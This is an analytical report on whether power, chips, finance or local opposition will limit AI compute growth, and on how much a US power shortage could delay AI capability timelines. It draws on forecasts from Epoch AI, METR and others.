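| Power at one campus | 1 to 5 GW | 10²⁸ to 3×10²⁹ |
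| Power across several American sites | 2 to 45 GW | 2×10²⁸ to 2×10³⁰ |
| Chips | 20 to 400 million H100 equivalents for training | 10²⁹ to 5×10³⁰ |
| Data | 400 trillion to 20 quadrillion tokens | 6×10²⁸ to 2×10³² |
| Latency | Delays on current chips and networks | 3×10³⁰ to 10³² |

Latency matters because a model processes each batch of text in a fixed sequence of steps, and larger models have more steps. Adding chips cannot make signals pass through the sequence faster. Developers can process more text in each batch, but beyond a certain size, the extra text teaches the model little.

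Epoch AI concluded that training runs of about 2×10²⁹ FLOP, about 10,000 times as large as GPT-4's, would probably be possible by 2030. Such a run would need about 6 GW. Epoch expected power to limit growth first and chip manufacturing second, but its estimated ranges overlap so much that this order was only a best guess.

Epoch AI assumed that American data centres would grow from 40 GW to 90 GW by 2030 and that 60 GW of this would go to uses other than AI, leaving 30 GW for AI. The best-supplied company might have a third of that and put 80% of its share, or 8 GW, into one training run.

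AI's power supply has already outgrown that forecast, which implied about 6.5 GW of AI data centres in North America at the end of 2025. Chip sales suggest that the United States alone had around 15 GW. Part of the gap arises because the 15 GW figure includes cooling and chips that buyers had not yet installed. If American AI capacity reaches 108 GW by the end of 2029, as the recent trend implies, the same shares would give one run 28 GW. That assumes a company puts 80% of its power into one run, which is generous because training now gets only about a third of AI's power. If the run got a third of the company's power, it would have about 12 GW, still more than the 9.5 GW that EPRI's median growth rate implies.

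### The claim that half of 2026's data centres slipped

In 2026 many news outlets reported that half of the American data centres planned for that year had been delayed or cancelled. The claim came from a February forecast by the research company Sightline Climate that 30 to 50% of the capacity due worldwide in 2026 would be late. Latitude Media (2026) reported that at least 16 GW was due, in about 140 projects, and that only 5 GW was under construction. The other 11 GW showed no sign of building work, according to Axios' *Global AI data center boom hits delays* (2026), though a large site usually takes 12 to 18 months to build. In March, Sightline Climate (2026) again described the forecast as a share of global capacity.

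On 1 April, Bloomberg applied Sightline's data to the United States, where 12 GW of data-centre capacity was due. Futurism (2026) reported that a third of it was under construction, while other accounts said 5 GW was. Soon afterwards, TechRadar reported in the headline of *If one piece of your supply chain is delayed* that nearly half of the planned data centres had been "canceled or delayed", although Sightline had counted only nine cancellations in all.

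SemiAnalysis disputes even the original forecast. Knuhtsen, Barkin and Eliahou Ontiveros (2026), in *Stop Saying Half of 2026 US Datacenter Capacity Is Canceled*, report that the two largest technology companies alone had more than 5 GW under construction. Over six months, the firm's forecast for the end of 2026 moved by about 1% for data centres that big technology companies build themselves and by less than 5% for those they rent. SemiAnalysis says Sightline took speculative announcements at face value, such as a 5 GW campus whose developer's website had little more than a contact button.

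SemiAnalysis sells a competing database, so it has reason to criticise Sightline. A steady forecast shows only that few projects slipped further than the forecaster expected, and developers may still have missed their announced dates. Sightline found that 26% of the 110 projects due in 2025 were late. Both firms agree that new and inexperienced developers have the most trouble.

Even the real delays are weak evidence that electricity limits AI, because Sightline attributes them to equipment shortages and local opposition as well as limited power. Munis (2026) reports that developers added 25 GW of planned projects in the last quarter of 2025, half as much as in the quarter before, but the slowdown might only mean that developers had become more realistic.

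### Are chips waiting for power?

If electricity were the binding constraint, AI companies would have chips they could not switch on. CSIS wrote in 2025 that the largest companies were in this position, and Microsoft's chief executive feared the same.

In Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), Josh You estimated that manufacturers had sold AI chips equal to 20 million H100s by the end of 2025, of which 12 to 16 million were running. Sales were growing so fast that, even without a power shortage, an ordinary three-month wait for delivery and installation would leave a fifth of all the chips ever sold out of use. The size of the gap also rests on assumed waiting times, since nobody has counted the idle chips. A severe power shortage would have lengthened installation times, but CoreWeave, which rents out AI chips, said its own fell from about three months to "within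 weeks" during 2025.

A company that expects to lack power can order fewer chips, so the absence of idle chips doesn't prove that power is plentiful. Growth in the largest sites is better evidence. Epoch AI found that the largest site had chips equivalent to 100,000 H100s in September 2024 and 760,000 in May 2026. At that rate, the largest site would have had about 1.4 million in late November, and Colossus 2 had 1.5 million. A lack of power has evidently not yet slowed the leading companies, though several had to generate some of their own electricity.

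Electricity supply looks tighter toward the end of the decade. Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues expect the American grid to add about 15 GW of dependable capacity a year, rising to more than 20 GW by 2030. That comes to about 70 GW from 2026 to 2029, which could serve 58 GW of new demand if the grid keeps a 20% reserve. On-site gas plants might add 27 GW, the top of the IEA's range for 2030. The total of 85 GW is less than the 93 GW AI would need on the recent trend, even if AI got all the new grid capacity. If other customers took half of the new grid capacity, AI could run short during 2028.

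Data centres could close the gap by cutting back at peak times, which reduces the new capacity they need, or by generating more power on site. SemiAnalysis expects on-site generation to grow far faster than the IEA forecasts, with data centres buying more than 50 GW of generating equipment a year by 2029. That seems optimistic, since the world's gas turbine factories now make only slightly more than that a year, and fuel-cell production is still small.

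### Memory chips and chip factories

Chips look at least as scarce as power until the end of 2027, the earliest the IEA expects the shortage of high-bandwidth memory to end. This memory sits next to the processor and supplies it with data. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) explains why it matters so much for running models. A model reads its parameters from memory for each word or piece of a word it writes, and for a long task it also has to read stored data about all the preceding text. The processor often finishes its calculations before the next data arrive.

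Epoch AI estimated that the world's capacity to run models is growing about 3.4-fold a year, while the amount of text that models process is growing about 10-fold. Rental prices for AI chips rose by about 30% in the first months of 2026. This increase doesn't show whether chips or power are scarce, because a shortage of either makes chips that are already plugged in more valuable.

Orders for new chips are more informative. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of the world's advanced AI chips, planned to spend up to $56 billion on expansion in 2026, and its customers were still asking for more, according to Scientific American's *What is the AI compute crunch—and how will it affect chatbots?*. Customers would have less reason to ask for more if they expected to have nowhere to plug the chips in, although they order far ahead and may want to keep chips from their rivals.

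The memory shortage gives power companies some time to catch up, but it could also make a later power shortage worse. If new memory factories open in 2028 and chip production jumps, demand for electricity will jump too, at a time when the American grid has no spare capacity.

### Money

Some people in the industry think that AI companies will run out of money first. The Information describes capital as the "primary bottleneck" and cites an estimate by Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, that a gigawatt of AI capacity can cost $50 billion. The article was introducing a panel of executives from cloud companies that borrow heavily to buy chips. Such companies feel a shortage of capital sooner than Microsoft or Google would.

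If the recent trend continues, American AI data centres will add 42 GW in 2029, which would cost $2.1 trillion at Huang's price. Carnegie Endowment (2026) puts the 2026 spending of America's biggest technology companies on computing at $670 billion, or about 2% of American GDP. Spending would have to triple in three years. It isn't obvious that supplying the power would be harder than raising the money.

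So far, lenders have been generous. In Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026), Campbell Hutcheson traced nearly $50 billion of debt raised for Anthropic's data centres and chips, a project Anthropic announced when its sales were running at less than $9 billion a year. Investors lent $34.5 billion to a company set up to buy Google's chips and lease them to Anthropic. Broadcom, which profits from sales of the chips, guaranteed most of that debt. The guaranteed part paid about 5.75% interest and the rest paid 8.5%. Another $15.2 billion is funding 1.43 GW of data centres, and Google has promised to cover some of the losses if the tenant stops paying rent.

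Hutcheson concluded in August that finance was unlikely to be the immediate limit. But Broadcom and Google are heavily invested in AI, so their guarantees would be worth least in a general slump, when lenders would most need them. The biggest technology companies also have less cash to spare. Epoch AI calculated in June that the capital spending of five of them was about to exceed the cash their businesses bring in.

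Investors then became more nervous, and the main index of chip makers' shares lost a quarter of its value in October and November 2026, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Chip Stocks Just Fell More Than 10% for a Second Straight Month*. Lower share prices make raising money more expensive, but companies had already financed most of the sites due in 2027, so any effect would appear later.

At one large project, money or demand ran short before power. OpenAI and Oracle had planned to expand the Stargate campus in Abilene, Texas, from 1.2 GW to 2 GW. Powerstack (2026), Sightline's newsletter, reports that they dropped the plan because of disputes over financing and OpenAI's changing forecasts of its needs. Other companies still wanted the site, and Epoch AI's database now lists an expansion at Abilene with Microsoft as both owner and user.

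### Public consent

On 3 November 2026, Americans in ten states voted on 41 local measures to restrict data centres, by CNBC's count. They sided against the industry in nearly every one, according to Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure*. By April that year, legislators in at least 12 states had proposed pauses on construction.

Local bans have mostly missed the large projects. Knuhtsen and colleagues found that none of the restrictions in force by June covered a data centre beyond the early stages of planning. Maine's governor vetoed a statewide ban, but developers had planned less than 5 MW there anyway. A company that meets opposition in one county can usually move to another. The November votes came after that analysis and were more numerous, so they could matter more for sites due in 2028 or later, whose developers are still looking for land and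 permits.

Public opposition can also keep a project from getting power. Oracle's Stargate campus in southern New Mexico was due to open at the end of 2026 with its own gas turbines. Its developers designed two separate power plants, each just small enough to avoid the stricter pollution rules for large ones. State regulators doubted that the plants would stay under the limit, received about 7,155 public comments and ordered a hearing. In April 2026 Oracle switched to fuel cells, which still need gas. The state had already refused to let the gas pipeline cross its land, and in May federal regulators demanded a full review of the route. SemiAnalysis now expects the first power in 2029.

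The New Mexico case weakens the argument that AI companies can avoid a power shortage by spending more. Oracle could afford the turbines and fuel cells, but it couldn't get permission for the pipeline. Most of the quick alternatives to the grid burn gas near where people live, so they depend more on public consent than a grid connection does.

### Why a shortage of total power need not cap the largest run

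A national or worldwide shortage would slow the whole AI industry, but the largest training run could keep growing for some time because the leading developers use only part of the world's AI compute. You estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic together used 15 to 20% of it at the end of 2025. The five best-supplied developers, these two plus xAI, Google DeepMind and Meta, probably used less than half. The rest went to uses such as recommending videos, choosing advertisements and running other companies' models.

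If the power available to AI had stopped growing at the 30 GW it reached at the end of 2025, a developer with a fifth of it, or 6 GW, could still train a model with 2 GW by giving a third of its share to one run. That is 13 times the power of xAI's Grok 3 run in early 2025. If the power of the largest run kept growing by a factor of 2.2 each year, it would not reach 2 GW until the middle of 2028.

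The leading developers are already taking a larger share of the world's AI compute. OpenAI tripled its data centre capacity in both 2024 and 2025, reaching 1.9 GW. In 2025, AI 2027's *Compute Forecast* predicted that the two or three largest developers would each have 15 to 20% of the world's AI compute by the end of 2027. You estimates that OpenAI already had 10 to 15% at the end of 2025. Anthropic has rented the whole of xAI's first Memphis data centre and part of Colossus 2 for up to $15 billion a year. The deal gave Anthropic the equivalent of about 300,000 more H100s without adding to the world's power supply.

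This room for growth will eventually run out. You gives the example of two companies that together start with 20% of the world's compute and quadruple their own each year while the world's total triples. They would have 40% in two and a half years and about 80% in five. After that they could grow only as fast as the industry, and to keep quadrupling their compute each year, the world would have to more than double its spending on AI every year. You thinks that would be possible only if AI made the economy grow dramatically faster.

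Governments could concentrate compute much sooner. In an earlier study, Epoch AI found that a national project pooling American AI compute in one organisation could, by the end of 2027, train a model of the size then expected for 2030. It also found that getting the power would be no harder than getting the chips.

### The United States, China and the Gulf

The United States leads the construction of AI data centres, so American power shortages matter more to AI than shortages elsewhere. In China, by contrast, the technology analyst Rui Ma toured AI centres in 2025 and found that people treated energy as a "solved problem" (Fortune, 2025). China's generating capacity grew by about 540 GW that year.

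China is short of chips because American export controls keep the best ones out and its main domestic supplier, Huawei, can't get enough high-bandwidth memory. Epoch AI estimates that even if Huawei smuggled in ten times as much memory as China makes for it in 2028, its output would be only about 11% of Nvidia's.

Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* describes a large Huawei data centre in Inner Mongolia with the computing capacity of 81,000 H100s and 170 MW of IT power. That is about 480 H100 equivalents per megawatt, compared with about 1,590 at Colossus 2. At Horinger's ratio, matching Colossus 2 would take more than 3 GW. China could find that much power far more easily than the United States could, so its cheap, plentiful electricity partly makes up for its chips' inefficiency, though not for a shortage of chips.

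If export controls on chips were loosened, China's power supply would become a much bigger advantage. The Council on Foreign Relations calculates that buying three million of Nvidia's H200 chips in 2026 would give China more computing power than it could make for itself until 2028 or 2029. China could then have some of the world's largest AI data centres.

The Gulf states have plenty of gas and money, and American developers can build there if they can't get power at home. The Emirati company G42 is building a Stargate campus for OpenAI in the United Arab Emirates. In June 2026, Epoch AI expected it to open in December, about 18 months after work began, with chips equivalent to 250,000 H100s. Epoch AI expected the campus to reach the equivalent of 2 million by the start of 2028, a little over half the size of the Louisiana campus that Meta plans to have running by then.

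The war in Iran has made the Gulf a riskier alternative. Epoch AI judged in April 2026 that a long crisis in the Strait of Hormuz, the sea route for much of the Gulf's oil and gas, probably wouldn't derail AI's growth, but could slow data-centre construction and interrupt Gulf investment in AI companies.

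## How would a power shortage change AI timelines?

*AI timelines* are forecasts of when AI will reach a given level of ability, such as doing the work of the best human researchers. A power shortage would push that date back if it left developers with less compute, less compute made their models less capable, and better algorithms did not make up the difference. The evidence linking power to compute is strong, the evidence linking compute to ability is weaker, and the evidence for the dates is weakest.

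### From power to compute

If training runs stay the same length and keep their chips equally busy, a run's compute grows as fast as its power multiplied by the efficiency of its chips. Suppose the power of the largest run has been doubling every year, a shortage cuts that growth to 1.3 times a year, and chips still become 1.4 times as efficient each year. Compute then grows 1.3 × 1.4 = 1.82 times a year instead of 2 × 1.4 = 2.8 times.

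After three years the largest run has 6 times as much compute as at the start, when the trend would have given it 22 times as much. The shortfall is a factor of (2 ÷ 1.3)³, or 3.64. To turn this into a delay, divide its logarithm by the logarithm of the trend's yearly growth:

*delay = ln 3.64 ÷ ln 2.8 = 1.25 years*

The developer is therefore about 15 months behind, unless it gives the run a larger share of its chips or splits it among sites.

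### Epoch AI's lead-time model

Electricity is only one of the things that take longer to obtain as AI projects grow. In 2025, Yafah Edelman and Anson Ho of Epoch AI estimated how long it takes to go from planning a project to using its results at each scale of spending.

| What the developer has to do | Compute investment | Lead time |
|---|---|---|
| Rent chips | Under $30 million | Almost none |
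| Buy chips | $30 million to $1 billion | About 6 months |
| Build a data centre | $3 billion | 1 to 2 years |
| Build a very large data centre or power plant | $10 billion to $30 billion | 2 to 3 years |
| Upgrade a chip factory | $30 billion | 2 years |
| Build an advanced chip factory | $300 billion | 4 to 5 years |

One analysis concluded that each tenfold increase in compute adds about a year of lead time. OpenAI had more than $15 billion of compute in mid-2025, and that amount was growing about 2.2 times a year. At that rate, the company would have a trillion-dollar cluster around 2030. Longer lead times would delay this to around 2035.

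The delay can reach about five years because each round of investment adds its own delay. Investment growing 2.2 times a year takes 5.3 yearly rounds to rise 67-fold, from $15 billion to $1 trillion. That increase in scale adds about 1.8 years of lead time. If each round takes longer than the one before, and the average round takes 0.9 years longer than today, the total delay is 4.9 years.

This works only if investors wait to see what one round of investment earns before they fund the next. Edelman and Ho think they will, because the sums are huge and the returns are uncertain. The second phase of xAI's Colossus cost nearly $10 billion in hardware, and investors reacted with disbelief when Sam Altman tried to raise $7 trillion in 2024.

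Epoch AI names several weaknesses in this argument. Better benchmarks might let investors judge a model's value before it goes on sale, and companies could start applying for permits before they have the money. A government could speed up the process, and xAI opened its first Memphis site in 122 days. Epoch AI also gives smaller figures for how much lead times grow with each tenfold increase. In one place it uses eight months instead of a year, and it thinks the growth might be only four months. By the same calculation as above, eight months would delay the trillion-dollar cluster by about 3.2 years and four months by about 1.6.

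Events since then suggest that some delays will be shorter than estimated and others longer. Investors lent nearly $50 billion for Anthropic's chips and data centres without waiting for the revenue to arrive. Epoch AI expected Meta's Hyperion campus in Louisiana to open in late 2029 or 2030, but Meta now plans to have it running by the start of 2028. However, Epoch AI's estimate of two to three years for a large power plant looks too short, because buyers who ordered a large gas turbine in September 2026 faced delivery in 2032.

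The model describes a company's whole stock of compute, not its largest training run. Epoch AI expected that developers could keep increasing training compute 5-fold a year for another one or two years by taking compute from other uses. By the end of 2027, they will have taken most of the compute they can from those uses.

### From compute to ability

Larger training runs have produced more capable models, but nobody has a reliable formula for how much more capable. *What does 10x-ing effective compute get you?*, from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, roughly estimates that ten times as much effective compute improves a model's exam results by about one standard deviation of human scores. Effective compute is the amount of compute multiplied by the productivity of the algorithms that use it. By this estimate, the 3.64-fold shortfall in the illustration would lower results by a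 little over half a standard deviation, roughly the gap between an average test-taker and someone who beats 71% of the others. The estimate comes largely from comparing GPT-3.5 with GPT-4 and is very uncertain.

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, has a more systematic measure. A model's *time horizon* is the length of the tasks it completes half of the time, measured by how long they take a skilled person. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) found that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. It predicted that limits on compute would slow this growth somewhat, and that developers would partly compensate by investing more in algorithms.

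Compute grew exponentially over the same period, so the two trends alone cannot show that one caused the other. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) therefore compares models of different sizes within the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families, whose developers used the same algorithms for every size. Ten times as much training compute lengthened the time horizon about 2.8-fold. At that rate, a developer with the same algorithms but 3.64 times less compute would have a model that manages tasks a little over half as long.

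The relationship held over about four orders of magnitude of compute, and a single slope explained 91% of the variation within the families. It flattened somewhat for the largest models. Whitfill and colleagues suggest this is partly because Meta trained every size of Llama on the same amount of text, and the fit improved when they corrected for it. Two families are a small sample, and the researchers call the evidence consistent with their theory but not decisive.

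OpenAI's models show that AI can become much more capable without a larger training run. *Pretraining* is the stage when a model learns to predict text, and *pretraining loss* measures how badly it predicts unseen text. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) points out that GPT-4o and o3 had about the same pretraining loss but scored 127 and 149 on an index of capabilities. Much of the gain came from *reinforcement learning*, in which the model practises tasks and developers reward its successful attempts. According to *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026), OpenAI's pretraining loss changed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later.

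Reinforcement learning also needs compute, but developers can spread more of it over distant sites. A power shortage at the largest campuses would therefore have done less harm in those years than the growth of the largest runs suggests.

### Do better algorithms need more compute?

Developers also find ways to get better models from the same compute. *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) examined more than 200 test results from 2012 to 2023 and found that the compute needed for a given performance halved about every eight months. That makes compute about 2.8 times as productive each year, which forecasters usually round to 3.

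If algorithmic efficiency kept improving threefold a year during a power shortage, effective compute would grow 1.82 × 3 = 5.5 times a year, compared with 8.4 on trend. After three years it would still be a factor of 3.64 below trend, but the faster trend shortens the delay to ln 3.64 ÷ ln 8.4, or 0.6 years. Ho and colleagues estimate that the compute needed for a given level of performance halves every 5 to 14 months (95% confidence interval), which implies a delay of 6 to 10 months.

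| Improvement in algorithms | Delay after three years |
|---|---|
| 1.8 times a year | 10 months |
| 3 times a year | 7 months |
| 5.3 times a year | 6 months |
| 10 times a year | 5 months |
| Slows in proportion to compute | 15 months |

The last row matters because researchers find better algorithms partly by testing ideas on small models and then on larger ones, and a company short of power can run fewer tests. Some techniques also give large gains only at large scale. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives an invented example of a technique that makes a small run 1.1 times as efficient and a run 100,000 times larger 4 times as efficient. If training runs stopped growing, gains like this would stop appearing. Davidson thinks such gains probably have little effect on AI companies' own measurements of progress, because the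 companies likely measure it every few months, and runs grow little in that time.

Whitfill and colleagues built a model in which the dependence is complete. Ability depends on effective compute, and the rate at which algorithms improve depends on experimental compute (*E*) and on the level they have already reached (*A*):

*dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) × E^λ*

Here *λ* measures how much extra experiments help, and a positive *β* means that ideas get harder to find. Eventually, *A* grows at *λ ÷ β* times the growth rate of *E*. If a company devotes constant shares of its research compute to training and experiments, every part of progress is proportional to that compute's growth rate, so halving that rate halves the growth rate of the time horizon.

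In the illustration, compute grows at 58% of its usual rate on a logarithmic scale, so ability does too. After three years, a developer has made only 1.75 years of progress. This 15-month delay is twice as long as it would be if algorithms kept improving at their usual rate.

Whitfill and colleagues applied the model to OpenAI's spending plans, as The Information reported them in September 2025. Under those plans, compute would stay on its old trend until about 2028 and then grow more slowly. AI that succeeds at month-long tasks half the time would arrive in 2033 instead of 2029. At an 80% success rate, the delay would be seven years. Harder milestones are delayed more because more of the progress toward them has to happen after growth slows. When the researchers allowed for diminishing returns to compute, even the delay for week-long tasks rose from two years to seven.

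These delays are probably near the upper end of what a power shortage would cause. The model assumes that research labour, whether human or AI, does not limit progress in algorithms. When Whitfill and colleagues added human researchers, halving compute growth cut progress by about 45% instead of 50%. AI systems doing research could reduce the effect much more, but the model leaves them out by design. The model also covers all of a company's research compute, whereas a shortage at one campus might leave most experiments unaffected.

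It is unresolved whether AI researchers could make up for scarce compute. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) estimated how easily AI companies can replace compute with research labour. The two were good substitutes in one version of the calculation, but a small change in assumptions, to account for the growing size of important experiments, made them hardly substitutes at all. The data on research compute and wages were also limited.

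Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, found that AI progress could keep accelerating without growth in compute or staff only if each one-point gain on Epoch AI's capabilities index made AI research at least 15% more productive. Their rough estimate of the actual increase was 9%, though it had been rising. So as of September 2026, AI progress still seemed to need more compute, and therefore more power.

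### The faster progress of 2026

In November, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), published the pretraining loss of 13 OpenAI models, going back to GPT-3.5, in *Perplexity and Intelligence*. He proposed that developers use this measure to agree limits on new models. OpenAI had tested all 13 on the same sample of its own code. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) analysed the data for METR in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*. The measure of loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards, about seven times as fast.

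Growth in computing capacity at the largest AI sites did not speed up similarly, so extra electricity is an unlikely cause. If AI systems are now helping to find much better algorithms, a power shortage would matter less than the three-fold trend implies. If algorithms improved 10-fold a year, the three-year delay in the illustration would shrink to about five months.

Another explanation for the jump gives power more weight. In *gw's Shortform*, the pseudonymous writer gw (2026) argues that OpenAI had failed to enlarge its pretraining runs for two years, then fixed the problem and applied two years of accumulated research at once, using computing capacity it had not exploited. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, had described a model from about March 2026 as two years of research coming together. If gw is right, the jump is a one-time gain, and further progress will need new chips and the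 power to run them.

The data could also be misleading. Mowshowitz reports that OpenAI changed how its models divide text into tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, which might distort the comparison. He also reports that the philosopher Toby Ord suspects a measurement artefact. The test sample is small. A rival of OpenAI has since published a similar record in Kaplan (2026), *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, which notes that loss does not account for reinforcement learning at all.

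### Forecasts of AI researchers in 2027

Many forecasts predict when human-level AI will arrive by choosing an amount of compute that would be enough for it, sometimes based on estimates of the brain's computing capacity. As *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) points out, these forecasts assume, but do not demonstrate, that this much compute would be enough. The AI Futures Project, the group behind the AI 2027 scenario, originally used METR's time horizons instead. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) admitted that nobody knows how long a time horizon an AI needs before it can replace a company's programmers. They added other measures, including how much AI speeds up programmers' work.

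In November the project brought its dates forward sharply. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all expect a *superhuman AI researcher* in 2027, unless companies deliberately slow down. They define this as AI good enough that a company would rather have it and no human researchers than have the world's best researchers and no AI. They give a 35 to 65% chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually every task before 2028.

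Their main evidence is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, with anything from 1.3 to 3 times plausible, and guessed that AI caused about 80% of the speedup. Lifland and colleagues take this to mean that AI alone makes progress 1.7 times as fast. They then extended several trends:

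| Method | Superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|
| Their full model, given a 1.7-fold speedup in November 2026 | February 2027 |
| Trend in AI's judgement about what to research | July or September 2027 |
| Share of Anthropic's research tasks that AI does | Late 2027 |
| Reported gains in staff productivity | Mid-2028 |

The methods share much of their evidence, so their agreement is less reassuring than it looks. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, and METR says the evidence it saw had several plausible interpretations.

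*nostalgebraist's Shortform* offers a less dramatic explanation. OpenAI's rate of progress roughly doubled in 2024, when it introduced models trained to reason at length, and Anthropic's did the same in late 2025. Each company sped up once, so Anthropic may have got the same gain from reinforcement learning later. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* fits part of this account, since three of its four measures of AI ability began rising faster around the time reasoning models appeared. If nostalgebraist is right, the AI Futures Project has mistaken a one-time gain for the start of an accelerating process. A simpler model by Thomas Kwa of METR, from February 2026, predicted that AI would do 99% of AI research and development in about 2032.

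### Why the value of new energy technology depends on the date

If forecasts of superhuman AI researchers in 2027 are right, a new power source would come too late to affect when they arrive. A gigawatt-scale data centre takes about two years to build, so developers will use sites that are already running or nearly finished. A late turbine or grid connection at one of these sites could still delay a developer by a few months. That delay might not matter much. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) suggests that developers could plausibly reach a superhuman researcher just by further training existing pretrained models.

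Power would still matter afterwards, because AIs that do research need powered chips to run on. Cunningham and colleagues warn that too little compute to run them could weaken the feedback from better AI to faster research. But new kinds of power plant would come too late to help in 2028 or 2029.

If an ability is due later, the slower responses have more time to take effect. Suppose, as before, that a power shortage begins at the start of 2028 and slows the growth of the largest run's power from 2 to 1.3 times a year. The table shows the delay for an ability that was due at the end of each year on the old trend. In the last column, new energy technology restores the old growth rate from the start of 2032. The first figure in that column assumes steady algorithmic progress, and the second assumes that algorithmic progress slows in proportion to compute.

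| Due on the old trend | Delay if algorithms improve 3 times a year | Delay if algorithms slow with compute | Delay that new technology avoids |
|---|---|---|---|
| End of 2027 | None | None | None |
| End of 2030 | 0.8 years | 2.2 years | 0 to 0.5 years |
| End of 2035 | 2.0 years | 5.8 years | 1.2 to 4.1 years |

The delay for the end of 2030 is 0.8 years, longer than the 0.6 years in the earlier calculation, because progress stays slow while the developer is catching up. Nearly all the help by then has to come from machines that factories already make, such as gas turbines and batteries, and from using less power. By 2035, better energy technology could shorten the delay by more than a year.

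The last column is an upper limit. Restoring the old growth rate would take many gigawatts of new supply every year, and small American reactors will probably not reach their first gigawatt until 2032 or 2033. Inventions prompted by the AI boom would arrive later still. So new technology could plausibly recover months of the delay by 2035, but probably not years.

The delays may also be partly temporary. Larsen and colleagues argue that if companies agreed to limit their models but kept improving algorithms, the unused improvements would accumulate, and a company could catch up quickly once the limit ended. A power shortage could have a similar effect. Researchers would still find ideas that work best in larger runs, and chips would still improve, so the first large block of new power would bring an unusually big jump in capabilities. If gw's account of OpenAI is right, something like this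 has already happened once, without a power shortage.

Beliefs about timelines therefore change which energy projects are worth funding for AI. A developer who expects superhuman researchers in 2027 should spend on finishing sites and getting more computation from existing chips. One who gives equal odds to 2027 and 2035 should count only half of the benefit in the table's last row. Half the benefit could still justify a large investment, because a year's delay at a single large site costs billions of dollars. A reactor or geothermal project that could help in 2032 needs money and permits in the next year or two, before anyone knows which forecast was right.
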